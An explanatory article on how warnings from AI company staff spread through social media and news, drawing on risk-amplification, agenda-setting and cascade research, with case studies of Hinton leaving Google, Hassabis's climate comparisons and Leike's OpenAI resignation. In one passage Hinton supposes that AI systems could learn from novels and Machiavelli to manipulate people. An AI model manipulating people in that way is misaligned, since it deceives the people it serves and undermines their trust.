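# How warnings from AI company staff become news, and how AI risk is compared with climate change and other catastrophes

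## How a warning spreads from a post to the news

An insider warning is a public statement of danger by someone who works at an AI company or recently left one. Since 2023, researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have made a series of these warnings, several of them when they resigned. Many are about the risk that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill very many people. The people who give these warnings and their critics often compare the danger with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which governments have dealt with for much longer.

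Similar warnings have drawn very different numbers of views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, compares resignation posts on X (formerly Twitter). A post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024. In February 2026, a post by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about a million in two days. Seven months later, a thread by Jacob Coxon, also of Anthropic, passed 100 million within days.

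Amplification is the growth of a risk message as people, platforms, newsrooms and officials pass it on and react to it. An insider warning tends to spread in stages. First, someone publishes a statement. Other users repost, quote and dispute it, and it reaches people who have never heard of the author. Reporters then cover it. The company replies, colleagues agree or object, famous people comment, and each reaction gives newsrooms a new story. Politicians respond with statements or bills, and then attention drops. A warning can stall at any stage, and the order can change. Social scientists developed most of the ideas that help explain this process before the AI boom, by studying election campaigns, reactor accidents and toxic waste.

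### Why a resignation carries weight

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted one framework for cases where the public reacts much more or much less than the physical harm would suggest. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it devastated the plant's operator and brought the whole industry stricter rules and more public opposition. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, hardly interests the public even though its harm is well documented.

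Kasperson and colleagues borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which a signal passes through a chain of transmitters and each one strengthens some parts, weakens others and sends on a new version. Their transmitters, or "amplification stations", include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, and friends and co-workers. A signal can also shrink on the way, as with radon, which they call attenuation. What happens to it depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols are attached to it. They expected open disagreement among experts to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, even when some of the experts are reassuring, and people who already fear the hazard would probably fear it more. On that view, a company can increase alarm by rebutting a warning.

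The idea in the framework most relevant to insider warnings is "signal value", which means that an event alarms people partly because they see it as a sign of what is to come. A train wreck that kills many may disturb few people beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can disturb far more, because people think it means worse is coming. Kasperson and colleagues list five kinds of event with potentially high signal value, and the message people might draw from each. One is the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in conscience", which people might take to mean that the managers are concealing the risks and do not deserve trust.

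Kasperson and colleagues wrote this in 1988, and it fits the AI resignations uncomfortably well. But the message is about the managers, so a resignation can convince people that a company is hiding something without telling them how dangerous its product is. The list is also a set of hypotheses. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause public alarm. Nearly any outcome fits it afterwards, since loud cases count as amplification and quiet ones as attenuation. The framework works best as a checklist of who passed a message on and what they changed.

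### Three ways to begin

Some warnings, including Leike's and Sharma's, begin as posts that reporters find later, perhaps because the posts are already spreading. The author chooses every word, and nobody edits or checks the post.

Other warnings begin with an interview. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023, he spoke to The New York Times. In such cases, an editor decides the story is worth running before the public sees any of it, and a reporter chooses what goes in the first paragraph. The reaction on social platforms is then partly a result of the coverage.

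An author can also do both at once, giving one newspaper the story in advance and posting as it publishes. This is probably the most effective way to start spreading a warning, but its effects are the hardest to study afterwards. If a post appears alone and the articles follow a day later, researchers can at least examine whether its reach drew the reporters in. When both appear in the same hour, views and articles increase together and each adds to the other, so the totals cannot show which contributed more to the spread.

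### What a view on X measures

X shows a view count beside most posts, and news reports about viral warnings nearly always quote it. A view is one display of a post. According to X's *About view counts*, a view by anyone logged in counts, wherever on X they see the post and whether or not they follow its author. Someone who sees it on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views, and authors who look at their own posts also add to the count. X's developer documentation defines the same kind of measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, and warns that the figure is "not unique".

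So 100 million views could mean that 100 million people each saw a post once, or that 10 million each saw it ten times. The count could include many people who scrolled past without reading a word. It also leaves out views of the post when it is embedded in a news article or shown in a screenshot on television. The number of X accounts that saw the post can't exceed the number of views, but the total audience could be larger or smaller than that number.

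Each post in a thread has its own view count, so a total for the thread counts the same person once for every post they read. View counts can also include paid views if a post was promoted. X lets the post's owner separate paid from unpaid views, but only for posts from the past 30 days, and everyone else sees only the combined number.

Most importantly, a view doesn't show agreement, because people who share a post to mock it raise its view count just as admirers do. Lichtenberg correctly reports more than 100 million views of Coxon's post, but then writes of "over 100 million accounts on X" that are "telling us" the public has become open to talk of an AI apocalypse. This confuses the number of times the post was displayed with the number of accounts that saw it, and assumes that those accounts supported it.

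View counts are still good for rough comparison. When one resignation post gets about a hundred times the views of another on the same platform in the same year, repeat viewing is unlikely to explain the gap. A difference of a third is much less reliable, as is a comparison across several years in which the platform and its users changed.

### What newsrooms add

Press coverage brings a warning to people who do not use X, and it also affects how much the subject seems to matter. This influence on which issues people and politicians think important is called agenda-setting. Research on it goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a 1972 study of the 1968 US presidential campaign by two journalism professors, McCombs and Shaw. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked them what the government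 should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they measured how much space and time each issue received in the voters' main news sources, which were five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks.

The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.967 between the emphasis in major news items and the emphasis among voters, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also tested a rival explanation, that people attend mainly to news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the emphasis among voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about that candidate's party.

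The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study lists only five main issues and high correlations come easily over so short a list. It also does not show which way the influence runs. Editors may have followed what voters cared about, or both may have followed the candidates. McCombs and Shaw said they had not proved the effect. They compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they could not tell whether any individual's priorities had changed. They quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who held that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Applied to an AI warning, their hypothesis predicts only that heavy coverage will push AI danger up people's list of important issues, not that people will agree with the person who resigned.

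What people conclude may depend more on framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines this as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that favours a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what someone should do. A story can favour a view on all four of these or only some.

His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants got the same choice described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all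 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option.

Reporters can frame a resignation from an AI company in at least two ways, even when they quote the same post accurately. They can present the problem as a badly run company, caused by its chief executive and fixed by new management, or as a danger to everyone, caused by a race between companies and fixed by a law or a treaty. Lichtenberg thinks something like the first frame weakened the impact of the 2024 departures from OpenAI. They came months after a boardroom fight there, and he believes much of the public took them for an internal corporate matter. He gives no survey evidence for that, so it remains a plausible guess.

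Entman put equal stress on what frames leave out. He noted that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, news stories presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions followed by war. They rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so few people could come to favour it. A report that describes a deadly risk from AI but mentions no remedy has a similar gap. He also cautioned researchers that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, since readers bring their own ideas.

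### When the reactions become the story

A single article about a warning is routine, but the cases that reach parliaments usually involve what researchers call a media storm. This is a sudden surge in coverage of one matter, sustained for days or weeks across many outlets. Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave set out the concept in 2014. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) traces it to the older idea of a "media hype", whose definition assumed that the coverage was feeding on itself. Boydstun and her co-authors dropped that assumption, so researchers can first establish that a storm took place and then ask what caused it.

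In her doctoral thesis on storms in the Belgian news, Hardy broke the concept into four measurable features: the size of the surge, how long it lasts, how abruptly it starts and whether several outlets join in. She also took up two mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed without testing. The first is that editors lower their threshold for related stories after a big event, so a second employee's remark that nobody would have printed a week earlier becomes news. The second is that newsrooms imitate one another because each feels pressure to cover what the others are covering. Hardy also points out that an outlet cannot run the same item twice, so it has to find new angles and sources, and reactions supply both. Several editors she interviewed said they kept a story going for as long as they felt they had to feed the public's "news hunger".

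This makes a media storm more informative than its name suggests, since the public hears about one matter from many sides. But space in the news is limited, so a storm pushes other subjects out. A warning that arrives in the same week as a war or a royal wedding has to compete for that space too, and may get less coverage for reasons unrelated to its content.

Reactions also spread to companies not named in the original statement, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption from all producers fell by more than a quarter. When an employee resigns from an AI company in protest, the reaction could likewise hurt its rivals.

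Politicians usually get involved once coverage is heavy. The news influences what they pay attention to, an effect called political agenda-setting, but the influence varies. In the research that Hardy reviews, opposition parties react to the news more than governing parties do, newspapers influence parliaments more than television does, and bad news draws more reaction than good. An insider warning is bad news, often in print, and gives opposition parties something to demand of the government. In *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) used US congressional hearings to examine whether a media storm influences a legislature more than the same amount of ordinary coverage.

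Attention then falls, a decline whose classic account is the issue-attention cycle of Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He was writing about the environment but meant the pattern to hold for domestic issues in general. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages. At first the problem exists but the public ignores it. Then people discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it. Next they realise what real progress would cost. Their interest then gradually declines, whether or not the problem has been solved. Finally, the issue enters a "post-problem" stage, which Matthew Cahn, summarising the model, describes as "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

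A media storm typically lasts a couple of weeks, while Downs's cycle covers the whole course of public attention to an issue and can contain many storms. A warning's disappearance from the news within ten days is therefore weak evidence about whether concern over AI has peaked. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* reports that organisations are busiest either at the peak of public concern or just after it, so counting bills only in the week of heaviest coverage could miss some of the official response. Critics have complained that Downs's cycle has too many stages and that he overlooked how new agencies and laws can keep an issue active after public interest fades.

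### Cascades, and why reach is not evidence

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives reasons not to assume that a warning has merit because it drew 100 million views and a week of headlines, and reasons not to dismiss it as hysteria.

They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They observe that Americans worry much more about industrial waste dumps than about deer, although collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. Dumps are in the news much more often than deer. In an availability cascade, this habit leads to a chain reaction in which people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it.

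Two motives keep a warning spreading. Some people have little information of their own and reasonably take their cue from others. Others go along to protect their reputation, because they would lose approval if they voiced doubts. Concern for reputation could push AI researchers either way. One employee might endorse a warning to keep the respect of colleagues who fear superintelligence, while another might keep quiet to avoid looking alarmist. Kuran and Sunstein stress that cascades can stay local, spreading through one group but not its neighbours. They also describe "availability entrepreneurs", who understand the process and try to start it to advance a cause, selfish or unselfish. They think these campaigns often do good by drawing public attention to a neglected problem, but sometimes do great harm.

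The first motive alone produces an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own private information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the research, describes an early street experiment in which a few of the experimenter's accomplices stared up at nothing and drew crowds who stared up too. Economists built formal models of cascades in the early 1990s, and a simple one requires only a little arithmetic.

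Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false. People decide one after another, in public, whether to believe it. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the correct answer two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not what evidence they had. Each person goes with the weight of the evidence, and if it is tied, they follow their own piece.

The first person has only private evidence and follows it, so the second can work out what that evidence was. The second person also follows their own evidence, because it either agrees with the first person's or cancels it out, in which case the tie rule is to follow one's own. Their choice therefore reveals their evidence too. If the first two people chose the same way, the third knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other, so they should copy the first two whatever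 their own evidence suggests. That choice reveals nothing new, so the fourth person is in the same position and should copy too, as should everyone after them.

| Evidence of the first two people | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone after them copies the correct answer |
| Both mistaken | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone after them copies the wrong answer |
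| One of each | 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 | The evidence cancels and the next two people start afresh |

Correct cascades are four times as likely as wrong ones, and a split only delays the start of a cascade, so one cascade in five is wrong. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2 percent.

The crowd is wrong one time in five, which is better than the one in three for a person deciding alone. But that figure never improves, because even after a million people have joined, the crowd's choice still rests on two pieces of evidence. If 101 people had written down their private evidence before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Kuran and Sunstein point out that such a crowd is also fragile. If one person openly shows a single piece of contrary evidence, the next person whose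 own evidence is contrary faces a tie again and follows their own evidence, and the copying stops.

X is messier than the model. Users can read the arguments as well as count the reposts, some know far more than others, and many repost things they do not believe. A post's early spread may not reflect anyone's knowledge, since Lichtenberg notes that a post can take off because of an algorithm's timing or which accounts happened to share it first. In that case even the model's four-to-one odds are too generous.

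How widely a warning spreads is not evidence that it is true or false, so calling a viral warning a cascade does not refute it. Kuran and Sunstein find striking examples of availability cascades in McCarthyism, but also in the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking. The evidence for an insider's warning is what its author saw at the company and whether colleagues with their own direct knowledge had reached the same view before it was posted.

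## Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and compares AI with climate change, 2023

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in the spring of 2023. He had worked for decades on neural networks, the layered computer models behind systems like ChatGPT, and reporters often called him "the godfather of AI". His warning about AI reached the public almost entirely through interviews. In one, he compared AI with climate change, and other AI leaders soon used the same comparison for different purposes.

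### One departure, many interviews

Metz (2023) broke the news of Hinton's resignation in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, published in The New York Times on 1 May. Hinton had notified Google in April and had since spoken by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. The article included Google's reply, a statement from its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, that the company was committed to "a responsible approach to A.I."

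Within hours, Hinton objected that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. In a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". Kasperson and colleagues thought people might take a resignation on grounds of conscience as a sign that managers were hiding something. Hinton was telling people not to interpret his resignation that way, and to worry about the technology instead of Google.

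Hinton had also raised the possibility of extinction while he still worked at Google, though he said less about it then than he did after leaving. In March, CBS News asked him how likely it was that AI could wipe out humanity, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his answer: "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

Lazarus (2023) met Hinton for the Spectator interview *The godfather of AI* ten minutes after the Times published its article, so the interview can't have been a reaction to it. Two days later, Hinton told the EmTech Digital conference that he was "sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. He also spoke to MIT Technology Review, the BBC, CNN and Wired. By 4 May, Fortune (2023) was running a story based on interviews he had given to other outlets.

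Hardy's point that newsrooms need new angles helps explain why the coverage could last a week. Hinton kept supplying them. He told the EmTech audience that AI systems would learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people, and he told Wired that "Snoop gets it" when the rapper Snoop Dogg mentioned his warning.

### How "might be more urgent" became "bigger"

Hinton compared AI with climate change in an interview with Reuters on Friday 5 May. Coulter (2023) reported the interview in *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, which Insurance Journal reprinted. Hinton said he would not like to "devalue climate change" or tell people not to worry about it, because "that's a huge risk too". He added, "But I think this might end up being more urgent."

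Hinton's comparison of AI with climate change was cautious. He said "might", and he compared how urgent the dangers were rather than how large they were. A danger can be more urgent because it will arrive sooner or because people are less prepared for it, even if it would do less harm.

Reuters kept "may be" in its headline, and so did most of the outlets that took the story from Reuters. SAN's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* lists seven headlines, six of which have "may be". These six are versions of one headline, which the South China Morning Post, The Japan Times and three others reprinted almost unchanged. In the seventh, the Romanian outlet Digi 24 wrote that AI "poses" a more pressing threat than climate change.

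Other outlets that wrote their own headlines differed in how cautious they were. The photography site PetaPixel kept the caution by using "may" in *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023). HotHardware dropped it in *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity*, as did Daniel (2023) in a Fortune article, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. Daniel also changed "more urgent" to "bigger", and wrote that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." before quoting Hinton calling climate change a huge risk.

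Of these four rewritten headlines, only PetaPixel's kept the "may". They show how editors drop a qualification, and that the full quotation can appear a few lines below a headline that contradicts it. The four weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how often editors drop qualifications. None of the headlines, including Reuters's, mentioned Hinton's remark that climate change is a huge risk too.

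### Is the remedy for climate change really better known?

Hinton told Reuters that he held his view because it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change. If "you just stop burning carbon", he said, things will eventually be okay, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He thought the danger was close enough that people should already be working very hard and putting a lot of resources into finding an answer.

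This is a better argument for research than for ranking the two dangers. If nobody knows the remedy, the search for one has to start long before the danger arrives, whether or not AI turns out to be worse than climate change.

Hinton's contrast is also less sharp than it sounds, because he judged the climate remedy by whether it would work and the AI remedy by whether anyone would adopt it. AI has an equally simple remedy, which is to stop building it. That spring, thousands of people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and, according to Daniel, told CNN that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't". But countries also hesitate to give up fossil fuels while their rivals burn them.

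He could reply that a country that closes its coal plants can get electricity in other ways, such as from wind turbines, while a country that gives up AI loses its benefits. Hinton wanted those benefits. In a tweet on the day of the Reuters interview, he wrote that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety. But there was no comparable substitute that would provide very capable AI safely.

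The argument continued into 2026. In a September newsletter, *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, Hopkins (2026) calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge. In October, the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the headline *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

### Hassabis and three uses of the comparison

In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, still the chief executive of Google's AI unit, DeepMind, also compared AI with climate change. He did so in a Guardian interview shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He did not count himself among the pessimists, although in May he had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

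Hassabis wanted governments to take AI risk "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". He told the Guardian that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, and that "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He also wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

Hinton and Hassabis both brought up climate change, but people use the comparison in three ways that need different evidence.

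Hinton cautiously ranked the two dangers when he said AI might be more urgent than climate change. Such a ranking requires some estimate of how bad each could be and how soon. Hassabis did not rank them, but some headlines presented his view as a ranking. *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* (Das, 2023) says he thinks AI is "as dangerous as climate change", and the IBTimes UK headline *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* makes a similar change. Hassabis could take AI as seriously as climate change without thinking it equally dangerous, just as a city can take floods and fires equally seriously without believing that they will kill the same number of people.

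Hassabis suggested modelling the oversight of AI on three existing institutions, one after another. The world would start with something like the IPCC, which publishes reports on climate science. Later it would add an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on Cern, the European physics laboratory. Eventually there might be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to audit AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called for an IPCC-style panel the week before. Such a panel could be useful even if AI is much less dangerous than climate change, but it is less clear whether the model fits. Hassabis admitted that none of the three was "directly applicable". The IPCC works mainly from published research, while much of the knowledge about the most powerful AI systems stays inside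 the companies that build them.

**Warning against delay.** This comparison uses climate change as an example of governments acting too late. It is the easiest of the three to defend because it depends only on the claim that acting early on AI would be cheaper or safer than acting late. But it doesn't fit well with the request for an IPCC. That panel dates from 1988, so much of the delay Hassabis regretted happened while it was publishing reports. Governments can ignore a scientific panel even when it settles what is known. The auditing body, which he listed last and put furthest in the future, would come closer to solving that problem.

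### Objections in 2023

A commentary from the American law firm Foley called Hassabis's message "hyperbole" and joked that he might be after a raise. It argued that recent AI could do incredible things but did not destroy the economy or enable terrorists to bring down democratic institutions. Hassabis had already told the Guardian that current systems posed no such risk, but that the next few generations might, once they had abilities like planning and memory. Anyone objecting to his view would have had to show that those abilities were far off or harmless.

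Commenters on the technology forum Slashdot raised sharper objections under the post *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. The comments are anonymous and don't show what the public thought, but some of the arguments are good. One reader asked whether treating AI like the climate crisis meant that the people most responsible would ignore it and campaign against action. This is a fair objection to using the climate crisis as an example of a risk taken seriously, though it supports the warning against delay. Another reader suspected that AI companies wanted money that should go to the climate.

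Others thought the big companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Someone replied that an ulterior motive for regulating AI doesn't show that AI is safe. The suspicion is still a reason to check what Hassabis proposed, since he ran a company that the rules would affect. It applies less to Hinton, who had given up his job.

One commenter insisted that climate change is an existential threat and AI is not. Someone replied that AI could become one "very, very quickly", while climate change progresses slowly. That is close to Hinton's original point about urgency, and it leaves open which would do more harm.

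### Katzenstein on risk and uncertainty

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein compares climate change and AI in a book chapter, *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer that knows how often houses burn down is dealing with risk, while someone predicting how a technology that does not yet exist will affect the world is dealing with uncertainty. Katzenstein argues that climate change and AI both involve risk and uncertainty, and that experts in both fields tend to present uncertainty as if it were risk.

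Katzenstein's climate example is a disagreement between two economists. William Nordhaus built precise models of what warming would cost. Martin Weitzman warned that this precision was false, because the greatest danger lies in unlikely but extreme outcomes, where the models are least useful. "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us," Weitzman said. Katzenstein makes the same complaint about "P(doom)", Silicon Valley's name for a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He thinks it "misdescribes unknown and unknowable uncertainty in terms of probability".

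If he is right, ranking the two dangers is a mistake, because the ranking depends on extreme outcomes whose odds nobody can reliably estimate. Hinton's "might" would then be about as strong a claim as anyone could responsibly make. The other two uses of the comparison would still make sense, since people can set up a panel or act early without knowing the odds. Katzenstein also cites the political scientist Bentley Allan, who found that climate scientists influenced the political agenda without turning large uncertainties into calculable risks. They presented warming as a security problem with uncertain and possibly catastrophic consequences, which is close to what Hinton did with AI.

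But Katzenstein's own evidence suggests that the two cases are less alike than he makes them seem. He reports that scientists agree warming is real but still disagree about how fast and how large it will be. He also writes that the people who build AI do not really understand how it works. Both problems are uncertain, but climate scientists have far more settled physics to work from.

Katzenstein also gives a reason to doubt Hinton's remark that things will eventually be okay if people stop burning carbon. Even after emissions reach net zero, ice caps will keep melting and seas rising, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. The two dangers also affect each other. He cites a projection that data centres' power demand will grow by 160 percent by 2030, but notes that AI might also save energy elsewhere, and thinks nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger.

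### What Hinton has said since

Since his 2023 statements, Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Katzenstein's statement that Hinton attaches no percentage to the danger is therefore out of date. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

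Eight days after that interview appeared, the Spanish newspaper El País published another, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). Its headline quotes Hinton as saying that he is "not a doomer" and sees a 1 percent chance that AI "will destroy us". On the same day, IBTimes UK published *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), whose full headline adds "unless robots are taught to 'care about us'". The El País headline gives no time span or condition for the 1 percent, so the figure may not measure the same thing as the 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who saw only the numbers would conclude that Hinton had become at least ten times less worried in just over a week. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

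His view of the remedy has changed more clearly. In 2023 he offered no solution beyond more research. By October 2026, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wanted developers to prove that their most advanced systems were safe before release, as drug companies must for the US Food and Drug Administration, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. That month he and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. He still did not expect AI development to stop, but Kennedy found him firmly in favour of slowing it down.

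## Jan Leike's thread and the OpenAI departures, 2024

Jan Leike blamed his employer, OpenAI, by name in a thread on X in 2024, a year after Geoffrey Hinton left Google and asked people not to blame the company. Leike helped lead the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future AI systems under control. His thread drew far fewer views than Jacob Coxon's would in 2026. Within a week, OpenAI had rewritten its contracts for departing staff, a change Leike had not asked for in the thread.

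### Ten days in May

Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence before anyone built it, and publicly pledged the team 20 percent of its computing power. Lawfare points out that this was a large promise from a company whose main expense is computing power.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Leike posted "I resigned" that night and gave his reasons on Friday, according to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI exec calls out Sam Altman for choosing 'shiny products'* (2024). He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted "shiny products" in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher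 resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team when its two leaders left.

Outsiders could check very little of what Leike wrote. The Decoder, a technology news site, inferred that OpenAI had not kept its 20 percent promise, but Leike gave no figures and only the company knew how it had divided its computing power. Whether a company puts products ahead of safety is also partly a matter of opinion.

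The same Friday, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied her central passage onto his blog. The agreement forbade signatories to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

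Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Saturday in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and that he had not known about it but should have.

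The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents. One letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told departing employees that to keep their vested equity, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Altman had also signed some of the company's equity documents, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that he did know about the clause. His signature made his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clause.

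By the end of that week, OpenAI had told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. It also promised to drop the ban from its standard exit paperwork. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported one exception, for agreements that bound both sides.

### Why the contracts mattered more than the quarrel

Lichtenberg guessed that much of the public saw the resignations as an internal corporate matter. The exit agreement was different because it applied to everyone who left. People could judge whether a company should be able to buy silence about safety without deciding whether Leike or Altman was right about it, so even someone who thought superintelligence was science fiction could object to the clause.

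The agreement also made former employees' silence poor evidence of whether OpenAI was reckless, because complaining might have cost them millions. Before the Vox report, a sceptic could reasonably have argued that if OpenAI were reckless, more of the people who left would have complained. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back any equity, but the threat could still have kept people quiet, because those who signed had no way of knowing that it wouldn't be carried out.

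Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. On 4 June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, and Hinton endorsed it. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

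- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

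OpenAI had already conceded most of the letter's first principle. The fourth is much harder for any company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when other ways of raising a concern had failed. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people would interpret the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. This was easy to do because the signers described no particular danger they had seen at work.

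### What OpenAI did not change

Dropping the clause was a real concession, but it required little of OpenAI, which said it had never used it. Giving safety research more computing power and more say over products would have required much more, and there is little sign that Leike's thread achieved either. The Next Web reports that two safety teams later closed. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. These closures are weaker evidence than a budget would be, because the work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

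The new exit papers also did less for people who still worked at OpenAI. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered fit to publish.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

The signers' complaint about the law got a slower response. Two Californian and three federal measures are relevant.

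| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US Senate | Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025; still a bill in August 2026 |
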